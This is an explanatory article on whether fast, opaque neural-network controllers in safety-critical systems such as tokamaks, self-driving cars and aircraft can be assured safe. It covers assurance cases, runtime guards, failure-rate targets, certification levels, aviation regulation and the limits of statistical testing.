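# Whether fast, opaque AI control of high-stakes systems can be made safe enough to deploy

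## The systems in dispute and the positions taken

Automatic controllers hold aircraft level, keep power grids at a steady frequency and brake trains. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules for these controllers by hand. They now also train some controllers, or parts of them, from data, usually as neural networks. Nobody can fully predict such a network's behavior from its design. Safety engineers, AI researchers and regulators disagree about whether such a controller can be safe enough to use where it acts faster than a person can check it and where its failures can kill.

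### How a control loop works

A controller reads sensors, computes a response and sets actuators, meaning the motors, valves, brakes or magnet currents that act on the process. Then it reads the sensors again to measure what changed. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and a household thermostat runs a very slow one.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, describe a neural network that controls a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields so that atomic nuclei fuse. Every half second the network receives seven numbers: the present settings of three actuators (the current in the plasma, the power of a heating beam, and how far the plasma's cross-section is stretched), measurements of the plasma's stored energy and of a quantity related to its stability, and a target for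 each measurement. It returns a small change for each actuator, and the simulator works out how the plasma responds. The network learned to choose these changes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, over some 4,000 simulated runs, so nobody wrote the rule it follows.

A loop like this controls the process using only its sensor readings. When Choi and colleagues added a false offset to the stored-energy reading, the network adjusted the actuators to bring the reading back towards its target, as a feedback controller should. But a controller that does this well leaves the real plasma off target by roughly the size of the offset, so even a faultless controller can do harm if its sensors are wrong.

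### High stakes, speed and opacity

The dispute concerns AI controllers that are fast, opaque and used in high-stakes systems. A system is high-stakes if it is what engineers call safety-critical. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment, or cause some other catastrophe. A controller is fast if it makes decisions every few seconds or less, often every few milliseconds. A component is opaque, or a black box, if nobody can fully predict its behaviour from an understanding of its design.

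A self-driving car typically revises its plan about ten times a second. At 100 kilometres an hour, it travels nearly three metres between revisions. Its opaque part is usually perception, the trained networks that use camera and radar signals to identify and locate what is around the car.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that warns of an approaching aircraft and advises a turn, climb or descent. It updates its advice about once a second. Engineers can build such a system by conventional means, but researchers have also trained neural networks to do the same job with much less computer memory.

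Fusion has the fastest control loop of the four systems. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used a neural network to control the plasma's shape on DIII-D, a working tokamak in San Diego. The network reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and sends commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the network sends 800 sets of commands. A failure on a research machine mostly puts the machine itself at risk, but Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, in *Robustness by Design*, expect fusion power plants to require more safety than today's experiments.

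Weapons are the oldest examples of fast automated systems that can kill. Close-in guns on warships can fire at an incoming missile without a human pulling the trigger, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. These guns have run on explicit rules for decades, so they are fast and dangerous but not opaque. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes the same distinction for nuclear decision-making, where the time available is minutes. It contrasts neural networks with rules-based systems, which follow the same rules each time, so others can replicate their decisions.

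Opacity, perhaps the least familiar of these features, can exist even when nothing about a system is secret. The DIII-D network is tiny by current standards, with layers of 132, 256 and 18 units connected by about 38,000 adjustable numbers in total. Its makers can print all of these numbers, but they could not use the printout to predict how the coils will behave in a plasma unlike any in the training runs. For large networks, the National Academies consider it impossible to inspect the internals for errors or for gaps in what the training data covered.

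The difficulty comes from combining speed, opacity and high stakes. If a chess program loses for reasons nobody understands, nobody is hurt. A network that reads X-rays is opaque and its mistakes matter, but a doctor has time to look at the image again. A warship's automatic gun leaves no time for that kind of check, though engineers can work through its rules before it goes to sea. When a controller is fast, opaque and high-stakes, none of these protections is available, and something else has to justify trusting it.

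### The vocabulary of assurance

Suppose the self-driving car meets a lorry that has stopped on the motorway. Being too close to the lorry to brake in time is a hazard, a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. To rule it out, engineers want a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, writing from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the classical form: whenever a condition ψ holds at the start and the system runs, it must finish in a state where a requirement φ holds. A car's controller does not finish in that sense, so φ has to hold at every moment of the drive. Here φ could be

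d > v² / 2b

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, v is the car's speed and b is the deceleration its brakes can deliver. At 100 kilometres an hour on a dry road, with b at about 7 metres per second squared, d must stay above 55 metres.

The inequality is easy to check once d is known, but d comes from the learned perception, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what counts as an obstacle in an array of pixels. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier of bird photographs. There may be gigabytes of labelled pictures, but it is unclear what a specification of a hummingbird would be. He calls a requirement "actionable" when engineers can refine it into something precise enough to check. An autopilot's duty to stay inside a marked area is actionable in this sense, but correctly recognising a Persian cat is not.

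Assurance is the work of justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that harmful failures stay below a stated rate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses the word for the result of that work, the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Engineers call the set of conditions in that scope the operational design domain. For the car, these might be mapped motorways in dry daylight, and a justification for those conditions gives little reason to think the car is safe in snow.

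The assurance case is the document that sets out the justification. In it, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0*, an argument based on evidence supports claims about the system. The car's assurance case might open with the claim that it hits stationary obstacles less often than some stated rate, and then divide this into smaller claims that the brakes deliver their 7 metres per second squared, that the software applies them in time, and that the sensors find the lorry early enough. Test-track measurements support the claim about the brakes, and analysis of the code supports the one about the software. The claim about the sensors can't be supported in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that the dependability tradition in engineering holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built by machine learning.

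One response is to base the safety case on a guard, a separate component that checks the opaque controller during operation and overrides it when safety is threatened. Control then passes to a fallback, which is either a simpler controller or a single fixed action such as full braking. The fallback is meant to bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without serious harm. A train is in a safe state when it is standing still. A car is safer on the hard shoulder than stopped in the fast lane, and an aircraft has no safe state until it lands.

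All of this has to happen within the time to harm, the interval between a dangerous event and the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. If the lorry comes into view 70 metres ahead, the car can travel 15 metres, or for about half a second, before it must brake.

### Four claims that are easily confused

People who say that safe control of this kind is impossible may mean any of four things:

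- No safe system of this kind exists.
- A safe one may exist, but nobody can show that it is safe.
- Somebody could show it, but only at a prohibitive cost.
- Somebody could show it at a bearable cost, and people should still not use the system, for moral or legal reasons.

Only the claims about whether safe systems can exist and whether their safety can be shown are fundamental limits in the strict sense, because no amount of money or change in the law would remove them. The two are easy to confuse. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, separates them with a proof that, in any formal framework rich enough to describe a fully general AI, the AI has safety properties that the framework cannot prove. This result is not evidence against the existence of safe systems. It also may not apply to the controllers at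 issue here, because Gumbau Mezquita exempts narrow systems that have stopped changing. A trained network whose weights stay fixed in operation, like the one Choi and colleagues tested, seems likely to qualify.

The reverse confusion matters less in practice. One safe controller would refute the claim that none exists, but engineers could know they had one only by showing that it was safe, which would also refute the claim that no controller can be shown to be safe.

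Cost is a different kind of obstacle because it can change. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that traditional assurance is "often costly and time consuming" even for conventional systems. Learned components increase that cost. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that a change meant to correct one error alters the network's behaviour on every input, so engineers must repeat all the testing and usually the whole training process.

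Some statements don't fit neatly into one category. Adelard says that with currently available technologies, the difficulty of defining expected behaviour, together with the limits of testing, is "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications. This is close to claiming that nobody can show safety, but the limit is not fundamental if better tools might lift it. Computational hardness is another borderline case. If every possible method of checking a network would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, nobody can show that the network is safe, even if a check exists in principle. If only today's methods are that slow, the obstacle is the computing time they need.

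Adelard also does not conclude that operators must keep AI out of nuclear sites. British operators have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a component that is less reliable than conventional software could still meet that standard if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. Even if a component cannot be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, rejecting it therefore requires a further argument about what it does in the system.

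Some people hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and no engineering result could answer that objection. Other moral and legal objections rest on doubts about whether a system can be shown to be safe. The National Academies note that some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning, and such bans would be much less justified if those doubts were resolved.

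### Three positions

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls the idea of a "safety-critical AI system" "a logical impossibility". Yao argues that safety engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, and that people turn to machine learning exactly where nobody can write such a list. The paper presents a set of theorems meant to confirm this. Yao also writes "This is not a declaration of impossibility", and leaves developers a choice between limiting what AI can do, accepting risk they cannot verify, and finding new approaches to safety.

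**A matter of sufficient assurance.** Goodloe holds that engineers can adapt established methods to machine learning wherever they have an actionable specification, as with ACAS Xu, and that they should build those systems first. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) asks for a set of states and a mathematical proof that the set contains no forbidden state and that the controlled system never leaves it once inside. Holders of this position think more work is needed. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes learned controllers as difficult to verify formally and calls for new ways to certify them.

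**Conditional on architecture.** Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, propose treating learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and having guards check them during operation. They want engineers to stop pursuing "Safe AI" and build systems that "Use AI Safely". Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. The safety claim depends on the guard and the fallback, regardless of how capable or opaque the controller is.

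Yao's position is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's than their conclusions suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque systems "an intractable problem", and they think that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically yield little credible assurance. They differ from Yao on what has to be safe. Yao's argument is mostly about the learned policy, the rule that maps inputs to actions, while theirs is about the whole system, including the guards that check and restrain the AI. A system can in principle be safer than its least safe part, but only if the guards can detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI, since perception is hard to provide without it.

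Goodloe disagrees with both about the component, at least for tasks that engineers can specify. For those tasks, the dispute is over how much evidence is enough, which is hard to judge until someone specifies how often the system may fail.

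## High stakes and the failure rates they demand

Two high-stakes systems can need very different degrees of reliability. Engineers treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by how often it happens, so once they know the severity, they limit the risk by setting a maximum frequency for the harm.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn this requirement into a rate. The aircraft of a modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in total, and the average flight lasts about 90 minutes. At the top of that range:

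10⁹ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁹ hours

To fly that many hours without a catastrophe, the type needs a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At exactly 10⁻⁹, a fleet that flew 1.5 × 10⁹ hours would have about a 22 per cent chance of avoiding such a failure, and one that flew a tenth as many hours would have about an 86 per cent chance.

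Regulators derived the same figure differently. Their guidance for large aircraft starts from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allots each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. This limit applies to a single failure condition, so a learned controller that could cause several would have to meet it for each.

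### Roads

Cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, a little over 10 per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which they round up generously to around 10⁻⁷. Human drivers cause a little over 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at the same speed.

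Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a tenfold improvement on human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and in his view even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. That would mean a rate between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a range that includes the aviation figure.

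The evidence for so large a factor is weak. Besides Diess's opinion, Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco, where a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, but they add that its poor initial response probably contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also report a judgement that people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers. All of this concerns how people will react, and none of it shows that a car ten times safer than a human driver would do more harm than good. If such cars replaced every driver in Germany, about 2,900 fewer people would die each year.

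### Accidents that kill many people at once

A single hourly rate doesn't distinguish a crash that kills two people from one that kills two hundred. To make that distinction, regulators of chemical plants, railways and dams often use a curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Both scales are logarithmic. Analysts estimate the frequency and death toll of every serious accident they can foresee, plot the curve, and check whether it stays below a limit line.

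Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, fixed one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Assessors commonly extend the line through this point with a slope of −1:

F × N ≤ 0.01 per year

An accident that kills 500 people must then be ten times rarer, happening at most once in 50,000 years. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants has a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The steeper slope reflects a judgement that one accident with a hundred deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with one death each.

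Slope matters for learned controllers because many machines may run the same network. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but if a manufacturer sends a faulty update to a million cars, they may all make the same mistake on the same foggy morning. The average number of deaths per hour could be lower than with human drivers even though the chance of a very large accident was higher.

Existential risks from AI allow no recovery, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest they might call for "exceptional assurance such as 10⁻¹²", a thousand times stricter than the target for aircraft. They describe this and their other allocations as speculative, because the right value depends on how many systems people deploy and how they use them. If the figure is an hourly rate, a single system would fail about once in 114 million years, but a million copies would together fail about once in 114 years.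 Few people would accept human extinction at that rate, so the target has to cover all the copies together.

### Integrity levels

Safety standards group these rates into a few levels, each with its own requirements for developers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate continuously, such as a car's steering, and the probability of failure on demand for functions that operate only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown.

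Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor runs out of control once every ten years, and an explosion would kill 50 people. Explosions will be rarer than one in 5,000 years only if the automatic shutdown fails less than once in 500 demands, a probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. If the explosion would kill 500 people, the line with slope −1 permits only one failure in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

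Aviation software follows DO-178C, which sets objectives for developers at each level but contains no failure rates. The rates come from the aircraft safety rules, which classify a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The table gives the rates for both schemes, with some of the evidence that developers must supply. The evidence for IEC 61508 consists of techniques that the 2010 edition highly recommends, and a developer who leaves one out must justify the omission.

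| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Tests that enter every subroutine |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Tests that run every statement; analysis of the code without running it |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Tests that take every branch; a specification in a partly mathematical notation |
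| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Tests of every condition's separate effect; formal proof |
| DO-178C level D (minor) | 10⁻³, for reference only | – | 26 objectives; tests against the high-level requirements |
| DO-178C level C (major) | 10⁻⁵ | – | 62 objectives; tests that run every statement |
| DO-178C level B (hazardous) | 10⁻⁷ | – | 69 objectives; tests that produce every outcome of every decision |
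| DO-178C level A (catastrophic) | 10⁻⁹ | – | 71 objectives; tests of every condition's separate effect |

Suppose the software sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. The test of separate effects requires testers to show that changing the height alone can switch the warning on or off, and that changing the wheel position alone can too. Level A also requires people other than the developers to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

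None of this evidence measures a failure rate. Software does not wear out, so it fails only when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start. Developers at level A do more to find mistakes than developers at level D, and the rate in the table is what regulators are prepared to believe afterwards. The accident record supports the regulators, since Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software against its specification. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, mainly to wrong safety requirements. A high level of rigour does not protect against a hazard that was overlooked when people judged severity. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

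This evidence loses its value when the software is a neural network. Ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs, so testers can find what they haven't tested by looking for branches that never ran. A network does much the same arithmetic for every input. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test case can produce 100 per cent coverage. A developer could therefore complete the coverage tests for level A and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace source code at level C and above back to written requirements, which they can't do with a network's weights.

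### What standards and regulators permit

A regulator might not approve learned components at some level because it has banned them there, or because it has no objection in principle but no agreed method for applicants to show compliance. Many of the restrictions in force in late 2026 exist because such a method is missing, and supplying one would remove that obstacle.

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it "will initially accept only applications where AI/ML constituents do not include" items at level A or B. It explains that there is little experience with its guidance so far, and that some means of compliance do not yet exist for the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows. The limit is stricter for ground systems. EASA excludes the top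 two software levels in one air traffic scheme and the top three in another, and its table of equivalents places the lowest of these excluded levels beside level C, which it accepts in aircraft.

Level C corresponds to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, while catastrophic failures must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA will therefore consider learned components only where the tolerable failure rate is 10,000 times higher than for the most dangerous functions. Applicants can't avoid this limit by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because EASA allows no reduction of the level for items inside a learned component. They can add protection around the component. EASA's options for dealing with leftover risk include a monitor on the component's output, with recovery through a traditional backup.

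Many fast controllers also fall outside Issue 02 because it covers only AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Both limits exclude a network trained by reinforcement learning to act without human oversight. EASA (2026) addressed reinforcement learning and operations without a human present in Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still listed the document as a proposal.

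None of these papers is binding law. EASA published its first draft rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step in a longer rulemaking task. For now, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

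The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), works case by case. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* does not yet contain detailed certification rules. The principles listed in a presentation of the roadmap (FAA, 2024) include working incrementally and using as much existing regulation as possible. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from AI that keeps learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first approvals to go to learned AI in level D functions.

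They describe one such case, from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company wanted a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. It chose this function because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is at level D, the lowest level that has any objectives. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with the results of tests against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance that relaxed no requirements for the network.

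FAA researchers are also studying learned systems at level A, the top level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a technical report from July, uses an approach called Overarching Properties, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to show that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. They could skip coverage tests that make no sense for a network, but they would still need a specification, which, as Goodloe's hummingbird example showed, learned perception often lacks.

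Europe and America hope to agree on a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. Their committee started from SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a study that set out to explain why the existing rules "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The first release will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for A or B.

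The timetable has been uncertain too. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. More fundamentally, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants evidence about the deployed network, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input shifts slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. Traditional software standards, by contrast, assume that a good process yields good software.

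Outside aviation, the nearest thing to a ban is an entry in IEC 61508. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among techniques for software design, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. This is weaker and narrower than the ban on neural networks that people often take it to be. A developer may use a technique that is not recommended after explaining the reasons and getting the assessor's agreement. The entry also concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults while it runs, not a trained network with fixed weights that steers a car.

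ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but other methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk. No sufficient set of methods is known for Class III, though a technology can leave that class once researchers find one.

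TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives developers information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, a step closer to a full standard. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Nuclear regulators have also stopped short of a ban. In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles set no numerical limit, but they base the care an AI system needs on the consequences of its failure and the autonomy operators give it. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, led by those of the United States and Australia, strongly advised against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial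 control systems. This advice is not binding, and it does not settle whether small networks trained for a single control task should make such decisions.

Cars are unusual because the public may demand failure rates as low as aviation's, but American regulators do not check for such rates in advance. A learned component that no aviation regulator would accept at level A can currently steer a car at motorway speed. The National Academies observe that the FAA usually works with developers from early in a project, while the road safety regulator more often becomes involved near the end. They want manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it enters broad use.

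### Which yardstick to use

The targets so far rest on different ideas of what is safe enough. Aviation uses an absolute rate, while the debate about self-driving cars usually compares them with human drivers. British law requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable. The HSE treats a member of the public's annual risk of death as normally intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

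These yardsticks can lead to different conclusions about the same car. With 40,000 deaths among some 340 million people, the average American's risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,500 a year, slightly above the British limit for the public. If cars ten times safer replaced all human drivers, the risk would fall to about 1 in 85,000. That is clearly better than human driving and far below the limit, but the makers would still have to reduce the risk further wherever practicable. Cars a hundred times safer would bring it to about 1 in 850,000, close to the level at which the HSE stops asking for further reductions. Diess's demand was about public opinion, but his factor of 100 is close to what a regulator would arrive at by applying chemical-plant standards to robotaxis.

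Human performance is an appealing benchmark, since a controller that causes fewer deaths than the person it replaces saves lives. But the benchmark depends on which humans are chosen, because the average for all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Many of the fastest controllers also have no human record to compare against. Nobody can control a plasma by hand every 250 microseconds, for example, so the natural comparison is with the conventional controller already in place. That is usually a harder test, because engineers understand the conventional controller and have years of experience with it.

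An absolute rate avoids these problems and is easy to state in a contract or a law, but it doesn't account for what happens if the system isn't used. An operator who rejects a learned component for missing a target may be left with something more dangerous. The British approach does account for this, which is why Adelard could argue that a component less reliable than ordinary software may still belong on a nuclear site. But it requires estimating the risk with and without the component, and for an opaque component that estimate may be little better than a guess.

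Setting the target is also a political choice. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that whether a risk is tolerable depends on who bears it and who benefits, and that societies differ in what they tolerate. A robotaxi exposes pedestrians to a risk they didn't choose and don't benefit from, unlike its passengers. Early users bear an extra burden because confidence in a new system is lowest when it enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethically sound if the initial risk is already tolerable and the estimated risk then falls with experience.

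EASA seems to be moving towards counting the benefits of AI as well as its failures. It told the 2026 conference that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but also that some applications make flying demonstrably safer. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned commentary, Proposed Issue 03 would let an application with a net safety benefit drop one assurance level. This reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. If the limit from Issue 02 stayed in force, a learned component in a level B function could qualify at level C, where EASA already accepts applications. Learned components would still not be allowed in flight controls whose failure would bring down the aircraft.

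## Testing and how much of it a low failure rate needs

The most direct way to show that a controller meets a target failure rate is to run it and count the failures. This doesn't require understanding how the controller works internally, so it can be used on a neural network as well as on hand-written code. But for the strictest targets, the testing would take thousands of years.

### From one decision to a ten-hour flight

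Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out the standard calculation in 1993, when both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center. Control software runs the same program over and over on new sensor readings. Suppose each reading has the same small probability p of making the program fail, whatever happened before. Then the probability of at least one failure in n readings is

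1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A controller that takes K readings an hour takes Kt readings in t hours. When p is small and n is large, the probability of a failure within t hours is very nearly

1 − e^(−Kpt)

Kp is therefore the failure rate per hour, and the controller runs for 1/(Kp) hours on average before it first fails.

Butler and Finelli's target was a probability of 10⁻⁹ of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, so ten copies would take about 114,000 years and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Each of these tests would also end with a single failure, which is too little data to estimate a rate precisely.

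Their target works out to a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. At the aviation limit, all these times are a tenth as long, which is still too long for any affordable test.

### Why fast controllers are harder to test

A flight-control computer that reads its sensors ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in ten hours. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, its probability of failure on each decision must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The network that shapes the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak makes 4,000 decisions a second, so its limit under the same target would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

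If testers run the controller in real time, its speed makes no difference to the length of the test, because a faster controller also gets through its decisions faster. Speed matters when testers can run decisions more quickly than they arise in service. Butler and Finelli calculated how long the test would take if each decision took a tenth of a second to test:

| Decisions in service | Allowed probability of failure per decision | Expected testing time |
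|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1.67 × 10⁻¹² | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 10⁻¹⁰ | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 days |

Testing could therefore confirm an extremely low failure rate for a system that decides once a day. Butler and Finelli considered even these figures optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing per decision and testers have to work out whether each answer was right.

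Computers have become much faster since 1993, and small networks need little computation. The DIII-D network needs roughly 77,000 arithmetic operations per decision, so a thousand processors that each do 10¹⁴ operations a second could run the 1.4 × 10¹⁷ decisions of Butler and Finelli's test in a day or two. Judging the results is the hard part, because whether a set of coil commands was right depends on how the plasma responds. Testers therefore need a simulator, which takes far longer to run than the network and is never perfectly accurate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers then limit confidence instead.

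Successive decisions aren't independent tests. Sensor readings taken 250 microseconds apart are almost identical, so a million of them from one calm stretch of plasma may provide little more evidence than a single reading. For a controller in a feedback loop, a more natural unit of testing is a whole flight or plasma pulse, and nobody can run billions of those on real equipment.

### How many passes are enough

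Testers would rather not wait for a failure. They usually run a fixed number of tests and hope to see none. If the true probability of failure per test were δ or higher, the chance of n passes in a row would be at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nδ). To keep that chance down to α, they need

n = ln(1/α) / δ

For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. If δ is 10⁻⁹, they need about 4.6 × 10⁹ independent tests without a single failure. The same formula works for hours of operation, and gives these figures for the rates that go with the levels of aviation software:

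| Failure rate per hour | DO-178C level | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time with 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | D | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | 460,000 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 46 million | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | A | 4.6 billion | 5,300 years |

A determined company could reach the rate for level C by testing alone. That also happens to be EASA's initial limit for learned components.

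IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. An annex to the standard lists 4.6 × 10⁹ failure-free hours as the amount needed for 99 per cent confidence at SIL 4, its top level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's table and argue that such figures make software look more reliable than it is. The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same every time. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail when the counter returns to zero. Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software resets the failure-free hours to zero, unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data.

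A network with fixed weights and no memory gives the same output for the same input however long it has been running, so the counter example is less worrying for it. The leap-year example is more worrying because it involves a condition that never came up during the test, and nobody can find such conditions in a network by reading through its code.

### A proposed certificate for 10⁻⁹

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems statistically, without looking inside them. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to cover, and the developer would test the system against both. The paper's example is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, a figure borrowed from aviation.

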